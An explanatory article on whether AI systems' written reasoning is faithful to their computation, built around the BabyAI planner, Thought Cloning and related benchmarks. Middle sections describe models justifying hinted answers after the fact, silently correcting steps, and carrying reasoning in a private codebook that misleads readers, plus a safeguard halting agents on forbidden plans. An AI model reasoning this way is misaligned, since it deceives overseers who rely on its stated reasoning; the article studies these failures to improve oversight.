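# Environments with known internal plans as tests of reasoning faithfulness

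## The planner's state, the agent's words and the agent's computation

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer or act. When a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, does this, the text is called a chain of thought. Robots and game-playing agents can produce one too, as a commentary on what they are about to do. Developers would like to supervise a system by reading this text, but that works only as far as the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. Faithfulness is hard to measure because, for most models, nobody has an independent account of the computation to compare with the text.

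Some artificial environments come with a hand-written solver whose working anyone can inspect at every step. In BabyAI, for example, an agent moves through a grid of rooms, doors and coloured objects, following instructions such as picking up a key. Its solver keeps its plan in an explicit internal memory. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used fixed rules to translate the solver's plan into short sentences ("open red door to explore") and trained a network to produce such sentences while it moved. A researcher can then compare the network's sentences with the solver's plan, but a good match is not evidence about the network's own reasoning.

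### Why an ordinary model is hard to check

A researcher with a copy of a model can record every number it computes, but there are an enormous number of them, and in general no one can translate them into the kind of steps a sentence describes. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the model's internal reasoning path as unobservable, which leaves a detector of unfaithful text with no direct ground truth. *SIFT* (2026) defines this missing ground truth as a yes-or-no variable for whether the computation described in the text, rather than features the text omits, caused the answer. Researchers can approximate this variable by constructing cases, such as ones where the model uses a planted, decisive cue without mentioning it, or by asking experts to audit the text.

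Most tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. A typical test inserts a mistake into the written reasoning, such as 1×2×3 = 8, and checks whether the final answer changes. If the model still answers 6, it did not use the written reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree with one another when its input changes. A faithful model must pass, but an unfaithful one can too, because the pathways that produce the answer and the explanation may not share parameters. When the two researchers ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely between tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

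### Four letters and some machine learning

In an environment with a solver, we can compare four things. The reference state, z, is what the solver holds in memory at a given step, such as a list of pending subgoals with "open the red door" at the top. The stated reasoning, w, is the text the trained agent produces. The activations, h, are the numbers inside the agent's network while it processes its input. The action, a, is the move the agent makes, such as turning left, going forward or picking something up.

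Only z belongs to the solver. In the main tests, Hu and Clune's agent received the same observations as an agent trained without sentences and had no access to the solver, so z could not influence its behavior. Any information it had about the plan came from training.

That training was imitation learning, in which researchers adjust a network until it reproduces recorded demonstrations. Behavioral cloning, the form that copies only actions, trains the network to predict the demonstrator's move from what the demonstrator saw. Hu and Clune's agent also copied sentences, from a million recorded episodes. At each step, the training procedure scored the agent's sentence and move separately against the solver's. Neither score involves h, so any internal procedure that produces the right sentences and moves on the training examples gets a perfect score.

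Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, such as a finished task or a correct answer, rather than similarity to a demonstration. It does not constrain h either, and it can change the stated reasoning without anyone checking it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trace one kind of unfaithful text to training that rewards the accuracy of the final answer but not the answer's dependence on the text.

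To learn something about h, researchers often use a probe, a small model that they train to predict a named quantity (say, the solver's current subgoal) from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this gap between correlation and use among the method's main limitations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. To confirm a hypothesis, a researcher needs an intervention or some other causal method. In an intervention, the researcher changes one part of the system, such as a sentence or an activation, and observes what follows.

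### Four questions that are easy to confuse

We can use z, w, h and a to split "does the agent mean what it writes?" into four questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Question | Name | What a researcher needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does w match z? | Accuracy about the teacher | The solver's record, step by step |
| Does w match a? | Consistency | A log of the agent's text and moves |
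| Does a depend on w? | Causal use | The ability to change the text and rerun the agent |
| Does w describe what happens in h? | Faithfulness | Knowledge of the network's own computation |

The literature does not keep these names apart. *Do What You Say* (2025), a paper on robot models, defines an "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. In the table, this is a failure of consistency. Hu and Clune's interpretability score also measures consistency. For actions other than navigation, it counts how often the agent announced the action in its sentences before taking it. The agent scored almost perfectly, even on tasks unlike its training examples, but the score would be just as high for an agent whose sentences and moves came from unrelated parts of the network.

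An agent's explanation can be perfectly accurate about the teacher and still be unfaithful to the agent's own computation. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked on the final digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. If the schoolbook method is the reference program, this explanation reports z without error and is consistent with the answer, but it describes h incorrectly.

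An agent's words can be consistent with both the planner's state and its own actions without describing what causes those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that a policy trained to imitate demonstrations can rely on the wrong cues, so that giving it more information makes it drive worse. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example, in which the camera image includes the dashboard and the imitator learns to brake when the brake light is already on. If the demonstrations also included a planner's sentences, such as "pedestrian ahead, braking", a network could learn to produce the sentence when it sees the pedestrian but to brake when it sees the light. Its words would match the planner's state and its own actions on every ordinary drive. If the light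 were covered, the network would still produce the sentence but would no longer brake.

Changing the text would expose that driver, because the braking would stay the same. But an agent can pass this test without being fully faithful. Suppose that a BabyAI solver, when it needs to explore, nearly always opens the nearest closed door. A network could learn to find the nearest door, write "open red door to explore", and then use the colour word in its own sentence to choose which door to walk to. If "red" is replaced with "blue", the agent walks to the blue door, so its action does depend on the words. The words also match the plan and the moves. But nothing in this network keeps track of unexplored rooms, so "to explore" describes no part of its computation. The colour word is faithful but the stated purpose isn't, which is a reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and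 Goldberg (2020) urged in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*.

The door and pedestrian examples are invented, but researchers have found that words and movements can also diverge inside a real robot model. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied G0.5, which writes a plan before it acts and produces both text and movements from one shared network, a design that should favour a close link between them. Editing an internal readout changed the side named in the plan in 88% of cases, but the paper concluded that language and action do not share one internal workspace in this model.

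Better task performance also does not establish that reasoning is faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a system's task performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the system decides. In their human evaluation of a leading driving model, higher-quality written reasoning only sometimes accompanied higher-quality planned trajectories.

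### Correctness and plausibility

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and from correctness, which is whether the steps are valid and the answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished faithfulness from plausibility and argued that measurements of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also excluded human-provided correct answers, because a model's wrong predictions need explaining too, and an explanation of a wrong prediction can be faithful.

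Shen and colleagues estimated how often correctness and faithfulness diverge. Two experts labelled written reasoning from four language models in logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology. Of 1,183 cases, 605 were correct and faithful and 204 were wrong and unfaithful. The remaining 374, almost a third, were mixed, with 185 correct answers that had unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong answers that had faithful reasoning. The annotators agreed closely, but they relied on signs visible in the text, such as skipped steps. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they were judging plausibility, so the exact proportions deserve little weight.

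Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful only if it is procedurally correct and reflects the model's decision process. For comparisons with a planner, a definition that leaves out correctness is more useful. If a learner has picked up a faulty version of the plan and writes down its faulty steps exactly as it computes them, its words differ from z but describe h. Neither a match nor a mismatch with z is enough to show whether the words are faithful.

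### How text and computation come apart

One main form of unfaithfulness is justification after the fact, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it. The Transformer Circuits researchers found an example when Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it cannot compute directly, by 5. The user's prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, and the model worked backwards from that to write 0.8 for the cosine. Suppressing the internal features for "4" or for "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8, which confirms that it derived 0.8 from the hint. On a problem that the model could solve, the square root of 0.64, a trace of its internal computation showed it computing the root of 64, and changing the hint did not change the result. So the text is not always unfaithful, and in short computations researchers can sometimes tell whether it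 is, though their tracing method is incomplete.

The same thing seems to happen without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. Sometimes a model argued for Yes both times, citing different release dates for the same film. By their criteria, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from about 3% to nearly 20% across the frontier models of the time. They acknowledge that the wording of the question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts then produce the answer. But their probes could partly predict the bias from activations recorded before the reasoning began, which favours justification after the fact but doesn't prove it.

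In the other main form, the text accompanies a computation it does not describe. The network may still need to write the text, because it computes something with every word it produces. Liu and colleagues built an extreme version by training a model to fill its reasoning with calendar arithmetic while it solved a puzzle about binary strings, although they found it hard to keep accuracy high. Barez and colleagues describe a milder version, the silent correction, in which a model works out a triangle's longest side as 16, then adds up the perimeter using the right value, 13, without mentioning the change. They suspect the mismatch arises because current language models process information along many pathways at once, and a single sequence of sentences can capture only some of them. The evidence for this comes mostly from smaller models.

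A variant that is harder to spot is text that carries information the model needs in a private code. Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason through a fixed codebook that swaps numerals and key terms for other words. Deleting such text should make the model's answers worse, so the text would pass a test of causal use, but a person who read it in the ordinary sense would be misled. A test can detect the code by rewording the text, which breaks the code. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclude that no single evaluation catches every form and propose a suite of tests. They also record that in September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for its model GPT-6 Astra.

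### What a known plan adds

A reference program determines z and records it exactly at every step, for any number of episodes, so annotators don't have to guess what the right reasoning would have been. This makes accuracy about the teacher measurable. Knowing the plan also helps researchers look for shortcuts, because they can build situations in which the plan and a suspected shortcut differ. For example, if the solver's next door is not the nearest one, an agent that has learned only to choose the nearest door will choose a different door from the solver.

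The plan does not determine h, the agent's computation. Even if the agent's words and moves match the planner's, we need a further premise to conclude that their computations match. Jacovi and Goldberg call this premise the model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They found that much of the existing work on faithfulness relies on it, but they did not endorse it. The driver that uses the dashboard light to decide when to brake shows how the assumption can fail, because it agrees with its teacher on every ordinary drive but makes its decisions differently.

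Researchers can use z as a list of things to look for in h. If the solver was holding "open the red door" in memory, they can train a probe for that subgoal, edit the activations that seem to carry it, and see whether the agent turns away from the door. Such experiments narrow down what h could be computing, but they leave other possibilities open. Researchers have a record of h like the one a solver gives for z only when they have built the network itself to a specification, so that its internal steps are known in advance.

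## How the BabyAI planner works and how its state becomes sentences

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, created BabyAI. Its solver supplies the plan z in Hu and Clune's experiments. Mila no longer actively maintains its *BabyAI* repository, but the environments are now part of Minigrid, a larger library of gridworlds.

A BabyAI world contains coloured balls, boxes and keys, and the doors between its rooms can be open, closed or locked. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and toggle a door. It can carry only one object at a time, and it must be carrying a key of the same colour to open a locked door.

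Templates generate the missions from four verb phrases (go to, pick up, open, put next to), the objects and their colours, and sometimes a location such as "behind you". Longer missions join several tasks with "and" or "then". Each level also has a verifier that decides when the agent has carried out the instruction, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *BabyAI Environments*. A mission can omit most of the steps needed to complete it. For example, "Pick up the grey box" doesn't mention doors, though the agent may have to open several to find the box.

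The agent's view covers the 7 by 7 cells in front of it and stops at walls and closed doors. Hu and Clune's version encodes each cell as three numbers: the type of object, its colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. BossLevel, the hardest of the 19 original levels, has nine rooms, so most of the world is out of view at any moment and the agent has to explore.

### The stack of subgoals

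BabyAI's hand-written solver, usually called the bot, keeps its plan in a stack of subgoals, adding and removing them only at the top. There are six types of subgoal. Open, Close, Pickup and Drop apply to whatever is directly in front of the agent. GoNextTo brings the agent to an object or cell and turns the agent to face it. Explore brings unseen cells into view.

At each step the bot examines the top subgoal. If the subgoal is complete, the bot removes it. If the bot can act on the subgoal, it produces an action. If something is missing, such as a key, the bot pushes further subgoals on top and must finish them before returning to the original one. It repeats this until it has an action.

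The bot runs inside the simulator, where the whole grid is in memory. To limit the bot to what the agent could have seen, a visibility mask marks every cell that has been in the agent's view, and the bot searches for objects only among marked cells. Without the mask, the bot would walk straight to a box it had never seen, which an agent with a 7 by 7 view could not learn to do.

The bot chooses its moves with a breadth-first search, which examines the cells one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The search finds a shortest path and does not continue through walls, closed doors or unseen cells. If loose objects block every route, the bot searches again as if they were absent, then pushes subgoals to pick up the obstacle and put it somewhere else.

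During Explore, the bot goes to the nearest unseen cell it can reach. When none is left, it opens the nearest closed door that isn't locked. It turns to a locked door only when there are no other closed doors.

### One mission, step by step

Suppose the mission is "pick up the grey box". The agent starts in a room with two closed doors, an unlocked red one and a locked green one. The green key is behind the red door, and the grey box is behind the green door. For each stage, the table lists the stack from the top down and gives a sentence in the style of Hu and Clune's translation.

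| Step | Situation | Stack, top first | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mission begins | GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | (no action yet) |
| 2 | No grey box in the cells seen so far | GoNextTo unseen cell; Explore; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "explore unseen area" |
| 3 | The whole first room has been in view | GoNextTo red door; Open; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "open red door to explore" |
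| 4 | The red door is open | GoNextTo unseen cell; Explore; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "explore unseen area" |
| 5 | Only the locked green door is left to try | GoNextTo green key; Pickup; GoNextTo green door; Open; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "pickup green key to open green door" |
| 6 | The agent has the key | GoNextTo green door; Open; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "open green door to explore" |
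| 7 | The green door is open | GoNextTo free cell; Drop; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "drop green key" |
| 8 | The key is on the floor and the box is in view | GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop | "pickup grey box to complete pickup mission" |

The published example trajectories don't include fetching a key for a locked door or dropping it afterwards, so the sentences at steps 5 and 7 are invented in the same style.

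The stack has a Drop at the bottom because the bot, by convention, plans to put down whatever it is told to pick up, so that its hands are free for the next task. In this mission the verifier ends the episode as soon as the agent has the box, so the Drop never produces an action.

At step 3 the bot opens the red door to look for the box. There is no key in its stack, though a person watching would probably guess that it was looking for the key, since the locked green door is visible. The bot keeps exploring even at step 4, when the green key comes into view. It adds the key to its plan only at step 5, after it has run out of unlocked doors, selected the green door and found that the door needs a key.

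### From stack to sentence

Hu and Clune's translation rules produce one sentence per step, usually a verb and an object followed by a purpose, such as "drop blue key to complete PutNext mission". A sentence can combine several subgoals. For example, "open red door" appears while the agent is still walking to the door, when GoNextTo is at the top of the stack and Open is underneath.

The sentences include the purpose because the same step can serve different ends. In Hu and Clune's example, the bot may plan to open the red door either to complete an "open" mission or to explore. If opening the door was the task, the bot then moves on to the next task in the mission, but if it was exploring, it looks into the room behind the door. Without the purpose, the sentence would be identical in both cases, and an agent could match the bot's words perfectly without having learned the difference.

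The translation still leaves out most of the lower stack. At step 3, the sentence covers the top two subgoals and the reason for them, but not that the exploring is for the sake of the grey box. At step 5, it covers the trip to the key and the door the key is for, but again omits the box. An agent that had lost track of its mission could produce the right sentence at both steps.

The sentences also omit the visibility mask. "Explore unseen area" is the same sentence whichever cells are unseen, so a match doesn't tell us whether the agent remembers where it has been. The sentences don't include any of the path search either. In one of Hu and Clune's example trajectories, "open grey door to explore" lasts for 67 consecutive steps, during which the text never shows the choice between turning and going forward.

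Hu and Clune also added noise to make the data more like human commentary. At each step, there was a 1% chance of inserting a random sentence with one to six random actions. The same trajectory contains the sentence "pickup green box to complete PutNext mission", though its mission involves only keys and a ball. A researcher scoring an agent's words against the plan should therefore use the bot's stack, or a clean translation of it, instead of the training text.

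In *Think Before You Act*, Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023) translated the same bot differently. They wrote captions from its subgoals but inserted a caption into the training data only when it differed from the previous one. Their agent chooses when to write, and a step without text means the last caption still applies. To compare such an agent with the bot step by step, we have to carry each caption forward. A correct caption that arrives three steps late will then count as three errors unless we score timing separately.

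### What makes a program's state a usable reference

A program's state can serve as a reference for stated reasoning if it drives the program's actions, if people can put it into words, and if someone records it at every step.

The bot's stack drives its actions because each move comes from the top subgoal. If we replaced the grey box in the stack at step 8 with a ball in the same room, the bot would walk to the ball. A commentary that a second program wrote by watching the bot would not drive the bot's actions, however sensible it sounded. Not every item in the stack affects those actions equally. For example, the Drop subgoal went unused.

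Only part of the bot's working is easy to put into words. A subgoal has a verb and an object, so it translates into a short phrase. The breadth-first search is equally part of how the bot chooses its moves, but its state is a long list of cells still to be examined, and people wouldn't normally call that list a thought. (Researchers who use A*, another route-finding algorithm, as their reference program do write out such lists in symbols.) In these experiments, z is therefore the part of the bot's state that someone chose to name.

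Younis's *optimal v0* is a dataset of 1,000 episodes by the BabyAI bot, totaling 52,366 steps. The documentation lists the actions and the observations, which contain the agent's view, its direction and the mission, but it does not list the subgoal stack. Anyone who wanted z for those episodes would have to run the bot again and save the stack.

### The same moves from different plans

It might seem possible to reconstruct the stack from the actions, which would make the recording unnecessary. The grey-box mission is a counterexample.

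Imagine a second planner that commits to a locked door as soon as it has explored the first room. We can call it the key-first planner. At step 3, its stack would be: GoNextTo red door; Open; GoNextTo green key; Pickup; GoNextTo green door; Open; GoNextTo grey box; Pickup; Drop. It opens the red door to look for the key. (BabyAI's own bot would hold this stack if the mission were "open the green door, then pick up the grey box".)

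Suppose also that the green key is in the second room, in the last corner to come into view. Both planners then explore that room completely, go to the key, carry it to the green door, drop it and pick up the box. Their actions are identical, so the log of actions fits either plan. Any number of further episodes in which the planners act identically would also fit both.

The two planners also get the same sentence at the red door. Both have GoNextTo red door and Open at the top of their stacks, and both are exploring, so each state is translated as "open red door to explore". They differ lower in the stack, which the translation rules don't use.

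To tell the planners apart, we can move the grey box into the second room, beside the key. The BabyAI bot walks to the box and picks it up. The key-first planner fetches the key, unlocks the green door, puts the key down and then returns for the box. The same test would work on a trained agent, which could have learned either plan, or neither, from the original episodes.

### OmniBot and plans written by someone else

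Malek, Choukrani and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, rebuilt the bot to test how well language models plan. They describe the whole grid to the model in text, with the coordinates of every object. Their solver, OmniBot, has the same full view, so it never needs to explore. In the grey-box mission it would still open the red door, but to reach a key whose position it already had, so "open red door to explore" would be a false description of its plan.

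OmniBot solves every instance in the benchmark, partly because Malek and colleagues dropped three of the 19 levels. Those three can generate impossible missions, such as one where the agent has to open a green door but the only green key is locked behind it.

The original bot starts from a mission, whereas OmniBot can start from any sequence of subgoals. A researcher can ask a language model for a plan, give the plan to OmniBot, and see whether it works. OmniBot is not told the mission, but it can add subgoals when it meets an obstacle. Malek and colleagues derive three scores from this. The Comprehension Rate is the share of missions that succeed when OmniBot may add as many subgoals as it needs, and the Precision Rate is the share that succeed when it may add none. The third score, the Assistance Curve Integral, measures how much of the solver's work the model's plan saves. For a mission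 that succeeds, it is

max(0, (M − N) / M),

where M is the number of subgoals OmniBot needs when it plans the mission from scratch, and N is the number it had to add to the model's plan. If M is 10 and OmniBot adds 4, the score is 0.6. A mission that fails scores 0.

The 2026 revision of the paper tested seven language models. On a single attempt, their Comprehension Rates were 76% to 89%, but their Precision Rates were only 36% to 72%, and every model's Precision Rate was zero on missions that take OmniBot ten or more subgoals. The models mostly left out steps such as opening doors and clearing the way. In a mission that mentioned a red door and a blue door, GPT-5.4 included a step for opening the red one but none for the other doors on the route.

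A model could satisfy the Comprehension Rate with little more than a rewording of the mission. For "pick up the grey box", it could plan only to go to the box and pick it up, since OmniBot would add the key and the doors. The Precision Rate is too strict, because it requires the model to write down in advance what OmniBot itself works out along the way. In the 177 cases where OmniBot added nothing to its initial plan, every model's Precision Rate was between 64% and 88%. In the 69 cases where it added three or more subgoals, six of the seven models scored between 0% and 12%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 44%.

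The original bot also plans piecemeal. At step 1 of the grey-box mission, its stack has three subgoals, none of which involves a door or key. An agent that wrote only "find the grey box" at that point would match its teacher exactly, while one that wrote out the complete route would be planning further ahead than its teacher. A comparison with z therefore has to use what the stack contained at each step. Malek and colleagues also avoid comparing a model's list directly with OmniBot's, because a mission usually has more than one valid sequence of subgoals.

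Two other tasks in the benchmark separate planning from knowledge of the rules. In one, the model predicts where a given sequence of actions will leave the agent. In the other, it writes a sequence that reaches a target. Kimi K2.5 predicted the final state correctly in 93% of cases with 26 or more actions, but it found a valid solution in only 36% of cases where the shortest known solution was longer than 30 actions. The two tasks used different levels, but Malek and colleagues think the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

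They also read the reasoning that two Claude models wrote out. The models proposed an L-shaped route, checked the list of objects for anything in the way, and shifted the route by a row or column if they found something. An agent that planned this way would produce routes that were either nearly as short as possible or invalid. The scores fit that pattern, since the models succeeded less often on larger grids but their successful routes stayed close to the shortest length. The written reasoning therefore agrees with the actions beyond single moves, although another procedure that favours direct routes could produce the same pattern.

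Because OmniBot accepts any subgoals, it could also produce demonstrations that follow different plans for the same mission in the same room. With the grey box beside the key, one could run OmniBot once with the box as its only target and once with the green door as its first target, and record the subgoal stack each time. An agent trained on both sets of episodes would learn from demonstrations whose plans differ in a known way, even on missions where the moves are the same.

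## Training an agent to state the planner's thoughts while it acts

In behavioral cloning, an agent learns to copy a planner's moves without seeing the search or subgoals behind them. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, kept these intermediate results and trained a model to reproduce them before choosing its move. A year later, Hu and Clune similarly trained an agent to state the planner's thoughts in sentences, and named the method Thought Cloning. Writing out the planner's steps improved both agents' performance. But Yang and colleagues' maze agent can choose a move only from what it has written, while Hu and Clune's agent can also use other information, so its sentences are weaker evidence about how it decides.

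### Cloning a search

In the maze task, an agent on a grid must reach a goal by moving up, down, left or right. The expert is a breadth-first search, like the one the BabyAI bot uses to find routes. After the search reaches the goal, it traces the path back to find the best first move. As it runs, it fills in an array that records, for each cell of the maze, whether the search has reached the cell, which move led there, and whether the path back passes through it. Yang and colleagues saved a copy of the array at each stage.

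They trained an image-processing network to turn each array into the next. In a new maze, the network starts from the map and keeps producing arrays until one of them marks the agent's own cell as part of the path back. The agent then makes the move recorded in that cell. If w₁ to w_L are the arrays that the network produces and a is the move, then

p(w, a | maze) = p(w₁ | maze) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_L | w_{L−1}) × p(a | w_L).

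Only the first factor includes the maze, so everything the agent needs from the map has to pass through the arrays.

Yang and colleagues trained agents on 5 to 40 mazes and tested them on 10 others. With enough demonstrations, behavioral cloning succeeded almost every time in the mazes it had trained on, but it never reached the goal in new mazes of 32 by 32 cells. Procedure cloning reached 100% accuracy in new mazes.

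One control agent learned to predict the arrays as an extra task but chose its move directly from the map. It did better than plain behavioral cloning in 16 by 16 mazes, but not in the larger ones. To do better there, the agent therefore had to use the record of the search to compute its move, not just learn to produce it. Some of the benefit may come from the many rounds of computation that this allows.

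In this design, the last array determines the move, so the arrays are guaranteed to have a causal role in the agent's choice. The agent carries nothing else from one round to the next, so a researcher can read its entire working memory. How the network turns one array into another is still unknown, and its method may differ from the search's.

The method's general formula is less strict because it lets the model use the original input at every stage, including the final choice of move. This helps when the record covers only part of the expert's computation. Thought Cloning uses this form, and the BabyAI sentences are a partial record because they leave out the path search and most of the subgoal stack.

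### Two generators and a two-part loss

Hu and Clune built their agent from two networks with separate weights. At each step, the Thought Generator generates a sentence based on the mission, everything the agent has observed so far and its earlier sentences. The Action Generator outputs a move based on the mission, the observations and the new sentence. Apart from the added sentence input, the Action Generator has the same architecture as their behavioral cloning baseline.

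They trained the agent on a million episodes of the bot's moves and translated subgoals, with a 1% chance of random noise at each step. The training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the agent's errors. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the choice of moves varied, the loss at each step is

loss = −2 log P(bot's sentence) − log P(bot's move),

where each P is the probability that the corresponding generator gave to what the bot did. If the Thought Generator gave the bot's sentence a probability of 0.5 and the Action Generator gave the bot's move a probability of 0.8, the loss is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22, or about 1.61. If the Action Generator became certain of the right move, the loss would fall to about 1.39. It would fall by the same amount whether the Action Generator had learned to use the sentence or had learned to ignore it.

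The weight of 2 makes errors in the sentences count double. It does not directly make the Action Generator rely on the sentences more, because the sentence term trains only the Thought Generator. The training signal from the moves, in turn, cannot reach the Thought Generator, because the Thought Generator passes on sampled words and the signal cannot travel back through sampling. Training therefore does not push the agent to hide useful information for the Action Generator in oddly chosen words, as it might if success at the task shaped the sentences.

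Early in training, the Thought Generator's sentences are mostly wrong. Hu and Clune therefore used teacher forcing, giving the Action Generator the bot's sentence in place of the agent's own. They reduced the share of teacher forcing from 100% to 0% during training, so by the end the agent acted on its own sentences.

Hu and Clune had first tried two other schedules. With teacher forcing throughout, the agent did well in training but often got stuck in testing. In one episode it wrote "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and kept to this mistaken plan until the episode reached its limit at step 2,880. They concluded that the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong thought. When they switched abruptly from 100% to 0% teacher forcing, the agent wrote nonsense such as "pickup door door". With the gradual schedule, an agent that wrote a wrong sentence at step 53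 had moved on to exploring behind a grey door by step 131.

### What the sentences added

Hu and Clune tested the trained agents on new BossLevel missions, the hardest in BabyAI, and averaged the success rates over five training runs. The table also includes Mezghani and colleagues' agent, which learned from captions of the same bot.

| Agent | Parameters | Training data | Missions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
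| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million episodes, moves and sentences | 96.2% |
| Behavioral cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million episodes, moves only | 91.2% |
| Behavioral cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 1 million episodes, moves only | 91.9% |
| Behavioral cloning, larger network | 83.9 million | 2 million episodes, moves only | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning network without thought supervision | 82.5 million | 1 million episodes, moves only | 65.5% |
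| Mezghani and colleagues' agent | about 124 million | 1 million episodes, moves and captions | 85.2% |

The network without thought supervision has almost the same architecture as Thought Cloning, but it trains only on the moves, and its first generator passes raw numbers to the second instead of words. Hu and Clune consider this the fairest control. Its gap of about 31 percentage points with Thought Cloning shows that the larger architecture alone does not explain Thought Cloning's success, but it overstates how much the sentences helped. The network did far worse than a plain one a quarter of its size, and its results varied widely between runs, so the architecture seems hard to train without sentences. The larger behavioral cloning network is a better comparison for measuring the benefit. Its failure rate was 8.1%, compared with 3.8% for Thought Cloning.

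Thought Cloning's advantage over behavioral cloning grew on missions unlike the training examples. Hu and Clune measured how unusual a mission was by the number of steps in the bot's solution, which averaged 84 in training, and by the complexity of the instruction, which averaged 2.7 points. An instruction gets one point for each task, an extra point for each "put next to" task, and one for each constraint on the order. For example, "put the red ball next to the blue box, then open the green door" gets 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points. They counted a mission as out of distribution if it needed more than 175 steps or had at least 4 points. Thought Cloning beat behavioral cloning at every level of difficulty on both scales. It also adapted better when both agents received further training on the harder missions, except at 4 points, where both were already close to perfect.

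These results are good evidence that learning from the bot's sentences makes a better agent, but they don't show whether the finished agent relies on its own sentences. The sentences could have helped the Action Generator during training and mattered less afterwards.

### Announcing an action before taking it

Hu and Clune measured interpretability with the Future Action Declaration Score, the share of pickups, drops and toggles that the agent announced beforehand. An agent that announced 19 of 20 such actions would score 0.95. The Thought Cloning agents scored close to 1, even on missions far outside the training distribution.

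Suppose we attach a second network, a commentator, to the behavioral cloning agent, which chooses its moves without words. We train the commentator to forecast the agent's next pickup, drop or toggle and to write the forecast in the style of the bot, as in "open red door to explore". This should be fairly easy, since an agent that walks up to a closed door will usually open it. If the commentator correctly forecasts 19 out of 20 actions, the combined system also scores 0.95, even though deleting the commentator would not change any of the agent's moves.

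In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues prove a general version of this point for robot policies that write their reasoning in stages. If the written stages produce the action, they must be consistent with one another and with the action. The converse is false, because a policy can write fully consistent text while computing the action through a path that bypasses the text. A high consistency score therefore doesn't prove that the text is faithful, although a low one can show that it is unfaithful.

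The score has gaps even as a measure of consistency. It measures whether actions were announced beforehand, so an announcement that never leads to an action doesn't lower it. The agent that was stuck on the blue box for more than 2,800 steps would lose no points for that stretch, because either it never attempted the pickup, which left no action to count, or it had announced the attempt. The score also leaves out turning and stepping forward, which are most of what an agent does. In the example trajectory that Hu and Clune published from the bot, they make up all but about 11 of the 213 moves.

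For some purposes, a reliable forecast is enough. Hu and Clune tested a safeguard called Precrime Intervention, which halts the agent as soon as its sentences contain a forbidden plan. They forbade touching red items, picking up balls or, in the hardest test, picking up the object the mission asked for. The safeguard prevented almost all violations without retraining. It would work just as well with the commentator, because an accurate warning is useful whether or not it describes the cause of the action.

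### Do the words steer the agent?

In the out-of-distribution tests, Hu and Clune also replaced the agent's sentences with the bot's. The success rate became nearly optimal, even on the hardest missions. Nothing else about the agent had changed, so the new sentences must have caused the improvement. The result also suggests that the agent's remaining failures came mostly from choosing the wrong subgoal rather than from carrying it out badly.

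This evidence is limited, however. The bot's sentences normally fit the agent's situation, so the experiment does not show what the agent would do if the words and the observations disagreed. A success rate also cannot show how many moves depend on the words. The words might affect only a few choices, such as which of two closed doors to open, while the observations determine the other moves.

The stuck agents offer weaker support. The wrong sentence may have kept the agent on the wrong course, and Hu and Clune used this diagnosis to find a better training schedule. But a single misreading of the scene could also have produced both the wrong sentence and the wrong moves. Those agents had also trained entirely on the bot's sentences, which were nearly always right, so their Action Generators had little opportunity to learn to disregard a wrong one.

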